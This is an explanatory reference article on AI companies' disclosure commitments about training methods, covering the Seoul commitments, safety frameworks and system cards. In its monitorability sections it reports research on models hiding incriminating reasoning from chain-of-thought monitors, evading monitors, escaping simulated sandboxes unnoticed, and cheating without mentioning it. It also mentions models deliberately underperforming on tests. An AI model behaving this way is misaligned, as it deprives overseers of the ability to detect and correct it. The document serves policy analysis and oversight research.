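# What AI companies promise to disclose about changes in how they train frontier models, and what their system cards say

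## Training methods and the documents that might disclose them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them and publish documents about their risks. A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, its safeguards and, to varying degrees, its training. The training method is the procedure that sets a model's behaviour, including the data, objective, rewards and order of stages. Companies revise their methods often, and some revisions affect how reliable the tests and safeguards in the card are. What companies tell the public about such revisions may differ from what they have promised to tell.

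### From raw text to a model that answers

A language model is a program with billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The main stages of training are easiest to follow with a single example question, such as "What is 17 × 24?"

In pretraining, developers run a very large amount of text through the model and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The model learns a good deal of arithmetic this way, but it only continues documents. After "What is 17 × 24?" it may produce "408", or it may produce "What is 18 × 24?", because on a worksheet one exercise usually follows another.

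Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text. If developers supply several thousand questions, each with a well-written answer, the model learns to imitate the pattern and responds to "What is 17 × 24?" with "17 × 24 is 408."

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from an answer to imitate. It might produce eight attempts at a problem. A scorer gives 1 to the attempts that end in the correct answer, 408, and 0 to the rest, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. If the scorer checks only the final number, training reinforces a lucky guess or a trick that fools the scorer just as much as sound working.

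For some years the scores came indirectly from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer the raters will prefer and use its predictions as the reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company pretrained GPT-4 on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned it with RLHF.

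### Reasoning models and their chain of thought

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it answers. For the multiplication above, the chain of thought might be "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, together 408." Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally, since it only means that the model writes out such steps.

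Developers usually make such a model by using RL on problems that a computer can check. A mathematics program checks a numerical answer, or a set of tests checks code, and the reward is 1 or 0. Raschka describes the recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model, in which DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and its format. The developers had also tried scoring the intermediate steps and found that it did not help. Rewarding results alone was enough for the model to start writing explanations, reviewing them and correcting itself.

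OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results from its training method to mid-2023, in an internal project named RLSlow. That was more than a year before the release, and a document published only with a new model would not have disclosed the change during that time.

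In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons why a model's written steps can be useful to someone checking on it. The first, necessity, is that some calculations can't be done without writing. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, with information moving only upwards. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the stack can hold, the model has to write down an intermediate result and take it in again with the next token. The second, propensity, is that models tend to write their steps out even on tasks where they could manage without, though this habit is less dependable.

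Latent reasoning takes place in a model's internal numbers and leaves no readable text. Every transformer does a little of it within a single pass, and some newer designs allow more. A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers again before producing any output. Raschka's example is Nanbeige, a small model that uses its 22 layers twice and so behaves like a 44-layer model without the extra weights. On this account, a looped transformer is roughly a bigger transformer and gives little cause for alarm.

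Others were alarmed. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used looping, and described part of the model's reasoning as no longer in natural language. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited how far it used looping. Strictly speaking, looping is part of a model's architecture, or internal layout, rather than a training method. But both can affect whether outsiders can read a model's reasoning, so a disclosure rule that covered only one of the two would miss much of what outsiders want to know.

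### Why a change can matter when scores stay put

Test scores are a poor way to detect changes in training method. OpenAI's GPT-4 report compares the model before and after RLHF on multiple-choice exams. The two versions did equally well on average, so the exam results alone would not have shown that this whole stage of training had taken place. Yet the same post-training improved factuality and adherence to the behaviour the company wanted.

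The larger safety problem is that tests and safeguards depend on assumptions about how the model was trained. Suppose two models have identical test scores, and neither mentions cheating in its chain of thought. During training, the first model's scorer saw only final answers, while the second's also read the chain of thought and deducted points whenever it mentioned cheating. The lack of such mentions is some evidence that the first model works honestly, but it is much weaker evidence for the second, because training could have removed the mentions without stopping the cheating. Since the test scores are identical, readers can distinguish the two cases only if they know what the scorer could see.

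That is close to the argument Korbak and colleagues made. Their forty or so authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Training on results alone puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought, they reasoned, so it may contain things that the model's final outputs have learned not to show, including an intent to misbehave. They listed four ways for developers to lose this advantage:

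- Much more RL on results alone could let the text drift away from legible English, since human-written and human-rated data would no longer hold it in place.
- Developers could reward or penalise the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or inoffensive.
- Pressure could reach it indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please raters may also change the reasoning.
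- A new architecture could move the reasoning out of text altogether.

The first three are changes of training method in the strict sense. A company could make any of them without a new product name or a visible jump in ability.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has since made this point more generally. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for the institute's *Loss of Oversight* and concluded that oversight now depends on "contingent properties" of AI systems, including readable reasoning, and that many of these properties are likely to erode. They counted more than twenty ways this could happen. The experts disagreed on some questions, including whether latent reasoning will take over. AISI recommended that developers track and report such shifts.

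By late 2026 the erosion was measurable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Astra was safer as measured by flags, but these other findings lower confidence in that result because a monitor can flag only what it detects.

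AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the same trend across several developers' models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relayed the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes; the limit for earlier models in the test was about 6 minutes. In another experiment, the monitor saw a model's actions but not its reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox, an isolated test environment, without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figure does not estimate behaviour in ordinary use. It does suggest that monitoring actions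 alone is a weak substitute for readable reasoning if that reasoning disappears.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) partly addresses how much of this comes from training method. It uses two proxies for monitorability, which OpenAI calls imperfect: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved performance without a chain of thought, while RL and training on text written by other models could increase control over its contents. These findings are general and do not establish what caused the decline in Astra. But all of these factors are development choices that outsiders learn about only if the developer discloses them.

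Monitorability test results are not a full substitute for disclosing the training method. Korbak and colleagues asked for such results in system cards, and OpenAI now supplies some. The tests catch a good deal but are still new. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), for instance, proposes measures of only legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer). A chain of thought could do well on legibility even if training had removed awkward admissions from it. Korbak and colleagues also wanted developers to disclose some decisions. They suggested that a developer that goes ahead with a new architecture lacking a readable chain of thought should document that decision in the system card.

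The same authors allowed that scoring the reasoning directly might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify making the reasoning somewhat less readable. Outsiders can assess that trade-off only if they know the developer has made it.

### Four kinds of document

A change of method could come to light in any of several documents, and they differ in timing and scope.

The first of these documents is the safety framework, which applies to a company's models in general. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A framework typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. It also covers when to test, how to protect the model's weights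 from theft and when to halt. The nine elements that METR found recurring across the policies do not include a description of how the company trained the model, so any promise on that subject has to come from an individual framework.

A system card describes one model or a small family of models, and Google calls its version a model card. Most of a modern card consists of test results. OpenAI's Astra card covers harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and many other topics. Cards can change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three later dates in the month it was published, correcting some health-test values and adding appendices on related products.

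A technical report is closer to a scientific paper. It describes how the developers built the model and how well it performs, so it is the natural place to describe a training method. Companies don't have to include the method, and many release a frontier model with only a system card.

The fourth document is Anthropic's Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of the risks from all its models. The company's policy has required it since February 2026. Because its timing depends on a regular schedule as well as on product launches, it could in principle include a change that no system card has yet covered.

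### From model cards to the GPT-4 report

The system card descends from the model card, which had rather different aims. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model. The proposal focused on fairness. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and customers had found this out only by using them, so a model card would break results down by group. The paper's two worked examples were for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

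The card's first section called for "information about training algorithms" and an account of how each version differed from earlier ones, which amounts to an early request to disclose changes. But Mitchell and colleagues added that the section did not require developers to "reveal proprietary training techniques". This exemption mattered little for a smile detector, because the card's main purpose was to report error rates for different groups of people. It became a problem when companies used the same form for models whose safety case depends partly on how they were trained.

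In March 2023, OpenAI published a long technical report on GPT-4 with a system card attached. After two sentences on pretraining and RLHF, OpenAI said explicitly that it would give no further details about architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or "training method". It cited competition and safety, and companies have continued to give these reasons. OpenAI also showed in charts that it could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but it scaled the axis for computing power so that GPT-4 stood at 1, which hides the actual amount. The company said it planned to share more with selected third parties.

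### A yardstick for disclosure

A reader of the GPT-4 report could reasonably say either that OpenAI disclosed the training method or that OpenAI withheld it. To avoid this ambiguity, this reference grades what a company publishes using the four levels of detail below. The levels were created for this reference and do not come from any company, law or technical standard. The sample sentences are invented and describe no real model.

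1. **That the method changed.** "We trained this model differently from its predecessor."
2. **What kind of method it is.** "We added a stage of reinforcement learning on long office tasks."
3. **What the training rewarded and what the scorer could see.** "A spreadsheet earned 1 if it passed an automatic check and 0 otherwise; the checker saw the finished file but never the chain of thought."
4. **Enough to reproduce it.** "We ran 12,000 updates with 16 attempts per task, using the tasks, checker code and settings published with this card."

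The GPT-4 report reaches level 2 on the main training process. It names RLHF but not what the raters were told to prefer, although OpenAI disclosed somewhat more about one safety-related part of the process.

A disclosure can reach a higher level without reaching a lower one. A company can state in card after card that its models learn through reinforcement learning, which is level 2, while it changes the rewards. Each card would be accurate, but none would reach level 1, because a reader could not tell that anything had changed. Readers need level 3 to distinguish between the two models with equally clean reasoning. Level 4 helps researchers who want to rebuild the system, but it also reveals the most to competitors. A reader who wants to know whether a chain of thought still counts as evidence usually doesn't need level 4.

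## The 2024 Seoul commitments: what they say about transparency and how they have been kept

In May 2024, four months before OpenAI released o1, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Critics often cite these commitments when a company releases a model without a system card, because the signatories promised several kinds of openness. All of those promises concern how a company handles risk. None requires it to disclose how it trains its models, although one argument partly supports reading such a requirement into them.

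### Who signed

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the original signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA and 01.AI joined later. Officials extended the list on 7 February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

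The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty, and no outside body is responsible for checking whether companies keep them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the government's announcement but said that "other regulatory measures" would have to accompany them. The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company with less capable models could argue that they don't apply to it.

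### What the signatories promised to make public

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. The word "training" appears once in the text.

The only promise about change is in the preamble. The signatories expected that their approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve", and they promised to explain any changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". The promise covers their approaches to managing risk, being accountable for it and keeping outsiders informed. It seems to meet level 1 of the yardstick, a duty to disclose that something is different, only for those approaches. A company would have to publish an update if it raised the threshold at which it would halt a release, but not if it doubled its reinforcement learning or started to penalise certain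 content in the chain of thought, unless it also changed how it assesses or limits risk. Because the clause covers the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", a company could revise even its approach to transparency as long as it explained why.

The preamble also lists current best practices, including a pledge to report publicly a model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. This pledge closely follows one that companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the older pledge into seven items that they could check, such as safety evaluations and societal risks. None of the seven concerns training. Hard-to-read reasoning is arguably a limitation that a company might have to report, but the company could do so without giving the cause.

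The commitments mention training once, in paragraph I, where the signatories promise to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Training appears there only as a period in which assessment should happen. The rest of the paragraph is more useful to someone looking for a disclosure duty, because assessments should also consider the context in which a company develops the model and how well its mitigations work.

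In paragraph III, the signatories agree to set out how they will choose and apply mitigations, such as "modifying system behaviours". Companies modify behaviour largely through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an account of mitigations will often mention some training. A sentence such as "we trained the model to refuse questions about making pathogens" would be enough, but it would reach level 2 at most and cover only the safety training, which may be a small part of what shaped the model.

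In Paragraph VII, the main transparency clause, signatories promise to be open about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, which range from assessing risks to assigning staff and resources. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under the text, each company makes that judgment itself. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* described the public promise as limited because of this exception.

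Companies "should still share" the withheld detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". "Should" is weaker than the "will" that introduces the promise of public transparency. A private briefing on a new training method would fit this clause, but the company need not disclose the briefing publicly unless it formed part of a risk assessment.

In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models. The exception for commercial secrets in paragraph VII does not apply to this promise. A company that used no outside testers could keep the promise by saying so.

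### Whether a company can explain its risk assessment without the method

The best argument for a wider reading starts from paragraph I. Suppose a monitor reads a model's chain of thought in thousands of test runs and finds no sign of harmful plans, so the company concludes that the model is unlikely to be hiding any. As with the earlier pair of models whose reasoning looked equally clean, the value of that evidence depends on whether training penalised the model for writing such plans down. Under paragraph I the company has to consider how well its monitor works, and under paragraph VII it has to be open about having done so. An account of the assessment that left out what the scorer could see during training would omit the level 3 fact on which the conclusion depends.

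This argument is persuasive for a few facts about training, but not for the training method as a whole. It doesn't apply to a company that rests its case on something else. For example, a company that argues its model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm can publish test scores without mentioning training.

The wording also counts against that reading. The commitments explicitly require companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, why their approach has changed and what part outsiders play. For risk assessments, they require only transparency about "implementation", which a company can plausibly provide by listing its tests and conclusions. The drafters are unlikely to have overlooked training information, since the 2018 model-card proposal had included a request for it.

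The commitments' exception for sensitive commercial information could cover training methods, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. OpenAI had already cited competition when it withheld GPT-4's training method in 2023. A company could accept the whole argument about monitors and still decide to give the information to a government but not to the public.

The remaining duty applies only when a published safety claim depends on a particular fact about training. The company should then publish that fact or, failing that, give it to a trusted actor. Even this would not get a reader to level 1, because a company can describe what information the scorer had for one model without mentioning that this was different for the previous model.

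OpenAI's history shows how little the text requires. The company already had convincing results from its reasoning method when it signed. Under the narrow reading, it had no duty to tell the public about the method, and under the wider one it would have had a duty only once it published a risk assessment that depended on the method.

### The frameworks due in February 2025

The only Seoul promise with a deadline was that each signatory would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

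Some companies had little to do because they already had a framework. OpenAI's head of global affairs pointed out in the Seoul announcement that the company had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before. Others published close to the deadline. xAI released a draft on the day the Paris summit opened. It then missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version (Çelebi, 2025) and published the next version in August.

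Nine days after the opening, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which grades how well each company has kept its commitments. The group found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. It also credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with policies that dealt with serious dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

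METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows where things stood in December 2025:

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Had not published one | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

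That was ten months after the deadline, so the top row includes latecomers as well as companies that were on time. All three Chinese signatories are in the bottom row, a gap that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) had noted a month earlier. Inflection AI is also in the bottom row. Its co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the Seoul announcement that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework in France.

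A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

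These criteria are much stricter than anything in the Seoul text, so a low score is not a breach. The more relevant finding is that most companies had attached phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important actions, including a pause in development, and that outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had kept its word. The Seoul text also uses "as appropriate" four times.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

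The best-known dispute over the commitments began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) asked in April whether the UK or US government institutes had tested the model, and Google's statement did not address the question. According to a later account in TIME, Google published an eight-page card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that described particular evaluations and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

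A Google product director explained to TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental", that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when it launched the finished product. But by then Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. The 63 parliamentarians who signed it accuse the company of a "troubling breach of trust", relying mainly on paragraph VIII. They also reject the "experimental" label, arguing that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it.

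A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson said outside testers had checked the company's models, including Gemini 2.5, and named the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the testers. But Google said it gave the UK institute access to Gemini 2.5 only after its release.

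The legislators had a good case on paragraph VIII, because "third-party external testers" barely explains how outsiders took part, and for four months readers could not tell whether a government had been among them. Their case on timing was weaker, since the commitments set no publication deadline except the date for frameworks and do not define deployment. Paragraph I requires a company to assess risks before it deploys a model, which Google said it had done, and to consider results from governments only "as appropriate".

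The letter is also evidence of how people read the commitments. Its signatories asked Google for a definition of deployment, a timetable for safety reports, and the names and dates of outside tests. They did not ask how Google had trained the model, even though they were looking for every promise it might have broken.

### Other late and missing cards

In February 2025, OpenAI also released a product, its Deep Research tool, before publishing the safety report. The report came out 22 days later, the same delay as for Gemini's first card. TIME reported that OpenAI, like Google, said it had tested the product rigorously before release.

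xAI went further. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card, and there was still none at the end of August. Fortune (2025) set this against the company's signature in Seoul, and xAI did not answer its questions. The company did eventually publish a card for Grok 4, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 2026, covers malicious use, loss of control and several dangerous capabilities.

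Then, in July 2026, the company, now trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 without a card. Readers had a level 2 account of the training but no safety results, which shows that a company can be open about one without being open about the other. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the company's statement that it had trained the model with Cursor, a coding start-up it had acquired. handyai's newsletter *Model Drop* noted the missing card but could still list reinforcement learning on software, data science, finance and legal tasks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the Midas Project argued that the omission may have broken a Californian law. SpaceXAI did publish a card for the later Grok 4.6, which noted that the model had received extra training on data from Cursor users.

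A system card can also be published on time but omit something the company promised. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of this in September 2026 over GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had said in a policy published in May that it would give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but the cards had no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, and it had assessed both models under its separate Preparedness Framework. The accusation concerns Californian law, not the Seoul commitments, which let companies choose their own thresholds.

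China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives a rough count for Chinese developers. It summarises a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 models, and nine of those models had results at or before launch. The 3.6% figure can't serve as a compliance rate for the Seoul commitments, because it includes models from before the summit and only two of the nine companies, MiniMax and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), are signatories.

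Wang and colleagues measured compliance more carefully, but for the White House commitments, which the Seoul signatories partly repeated. They scored sixteen companies yes or no on 30 indicators, using only what each company had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A "no" could mean that a company had broken a commitment or only that it had not disclosed what it did, since most of the White House commitments did not require publication. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that future commitments require companies to show how they have met them. Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments had gone some way towards this, but companies kept the right to decide what to leave out.

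### Whether companies explain their changes

Companies have revised their frameworks often and sometimes drastically, so the preamble's promise to explain changes has applied many times. In the Future of Life Institute's safety index of July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger points, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Paragraph IV includes a commitment to stop in extreme cases.

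Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek failed. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, which lets outsiders examine the models.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tried to measure whether companies had announced such changes. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment, then checked each substantive change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Eight of the revisions Zhu studied came with an account, and those eight contained 392 substantive changes. For 64% of these changes, a reader could not have learned from the account both that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure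 falls to 30% if the account only has to point to the right group of commitments.

Companies were more likely to omit changes that weakened a commitment, failing the strict test for 70% of them, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, had described one of its thresholds as a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling of the pace. It later removed the doubling while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but did not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Its account of that version omitted 27 of the 86 changes, even by the lenient test.

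Zhu relied on Claude models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether an announcement was full or partial, but they largely agreed about whether a company had mentioned a change at all, so 30% is the more reliable figure. It still isn't a rate of broken promises, because the companies promised in Seoul to be open about changes and to give reasons, but did not promise a complete list. A long blog post on why a policy has changed may keep that promise while leaving many individual changes unmentioned. xAI can't make this defence, because Zhu traced 88 substantive changes across four revisions of its framework and found no account of any of them.

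## What the three company frameworks promise to publish

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide, in its own framework, how much to tell the public, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made very different promises. OpenAI promises to publish facts about a model's development if those facts were decisive in its decision to release the model. Anthropic promises to publish a regular report on the risks of its models and to mention notable changes in its safety measures. Google promises the public nothing in its framework and only aims to inform governments in something close to an emergency. None of the three has promised to announce a new training method as such, though OpenAI's or Anthropic's wording would cover some new methods.

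### The current versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April. It was still the newest edition on the company's list on 23 September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). No later version of either document seems to have appeared by early December.

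OpenAI's position is less settled. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a revision was under way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted the same day, OpenAI said it was concerned by a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability.

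OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that threshold. The post still linked to the company's page introducing the April 2025 version of the framework. In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the threshold, which apparently did not happen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, covers the company's safety practice from research to release and has a section on disclosing incidents, but it isn't a new version of the framework. Version 2 therefore still seems to be in force, and its disclosure clause may soon change.

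### OpenAI and the "decisive" facts

OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, at which a model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it needs them during development too. In section 5.2 of its framework, OpenAI promises that for "major deployments" it will publish the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model. It will also publish other context about the model's development or capabilities if that context "was decisive in the decision to deploy".

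OpenAI's clause is the closest any of the three companies comes to promising the public an account of its training. "Development" is broad enough to include the data, the rewards and the order of the stages, and the word "will" makes the clause a commitment. It could even lead to a level 3 disclosure. If a release depended on what the scorer could see during training, OpenAI would have to publish that, unless it used its right to redact or summarise.

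How often this happens depends on what "decisive" means, which OpenAI does not define. In ordinary use, a fact is decisive if the decision would have gone the other way without it. Suppose a new model is good at hacking, and OpenAI's advisers worry that it might hide its plans. A monitor finds nothing suspicious in the model's chain of thought. This reassures the advisers only because the scorer had no access to the chain of thought during training, so the model had no reason to learn to keep suspicious reasoning out of it. OpenAI would have to publish that fact about training, because without it the advisers would have held the model back.

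If the same training instead produces a model that scores well below every High threshold, those scores are enough to justify the release. Even an entirely new training method makes no difference to OpenAI's decision. This is probably true of most changes in method. Developers make them to improve a model's abilities, and the people who decide on the release see their effect only in test scores.

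The word "decisive" also tends to exclude bad news. If a programming error let the scorer penalise admissions of cheating for part of the training, and OpenAI released the model anyway because other evidence looked good, that other evidence would be decisive in the decision to deploy. The error would not be, because it counted against release and was outweighed. A candid account of the company's reasons would include the error, so the promise to publish reasons may be more useful here than the one about development. But a company can give its reasons for a decision without discussing the objections. A similar problem arises when two independent pieces of evidence would each have been enough for release, since strictly speaking neither was decisive.

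Only OpenAI can apply the test. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a person they name makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI does not assign anyone outside the company to check whether the published account includes everything that mattered. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which gives them some chance of noticing an omission, but the summary need not mention training.

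For a model above a High threshold, OpenAI also promises information about its safeguards, which will probably reveal more about training than the clause on development does. Several of the safeguards listed as examples in an appendix to the framework are forms of training: teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data, and training the model to resist attempts to trick it. An account of these would usually reach level 2, but only for safety training.

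The same appendix covers protection against a misaligned model, one that causes harm through its own aims or behaviour rather than at a user's request. One suggested safeguard is to let human reviewers read the model's reasoning, provided the reasoning is faithful and understandable. A company that relies on this safeguard can hardly explain why it works without mentioning how it treated the reasoning in training. OpenAI now relies on it a good deal. The August post lists expanded chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's stronger safeguards, and Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The more a release depends on reading the chain of thought, the more likely it is that some fact about its training will be decisive.

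Even then, a reader would not learn whether anything had changed, because Section 5.2 does not call for a comparison with the previous model. A disclosure could therefore reach level 3 without reaching level 1. Elsewhere, the framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges doing so. OpenAI also promises to share, "where feasible", summaries of its research on some less settled risks, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests.

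There is a reasonable case for such a selective promise. OpenAI says it is meant to make the public aware of what frontier models can do, and test results matter more for that than engineering details. A reader who wants to judge a release needs the facts it depended on, while a complete description of the training would mostly interest competitors.

OpenAI says in the framework's introduction that advances in reasoning had allowed it to unlock new abilities with less training than before, so it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. This change of method was important enough to alter how the company tested all its models, yet section 5.2 requires OpenAI to publish such a change only if it is decisive for a particular release.

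### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic's promises centre on the Risk Report, which it says it will publish every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and any internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports.

Section 3.3 of the policy sets out the contents. Anthropic has to describe:

- the threats it considers and how it chose them;
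- its evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves, including test results;
- the measures it has taken to reduce risk, and how well they work;
- "additional relevant factors", meaning anything else material to its analysis.

The report must then estimate the remaining risk, both for each threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also review what has changed since the previous report. If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk, and defends continuing partly by pointing to its competitors, it must give readers a further analysis of those competitors and of the benefits of continuing.

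Training methods are not on the list, but a change of method could come under several of these headings.

The most promising commitment is Anthropic's duty to report changes in how it reduces risk. Under section 3.2, once a Risk Report has described a safety measure, the company must either keep to it or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. These measures include work on alignment, which means giving a model the aims and behaviour its developers intend, and much of that work is training. If a March report stated that Anthropic's scorers never see the chain of thought, and in May the company began to penalise reasoning it considered too long, the next report should mention the change and discuss its effect on risk. That would be a level 1 disclosure. Neither OpenAI nor Google has accepted a comparable duty.

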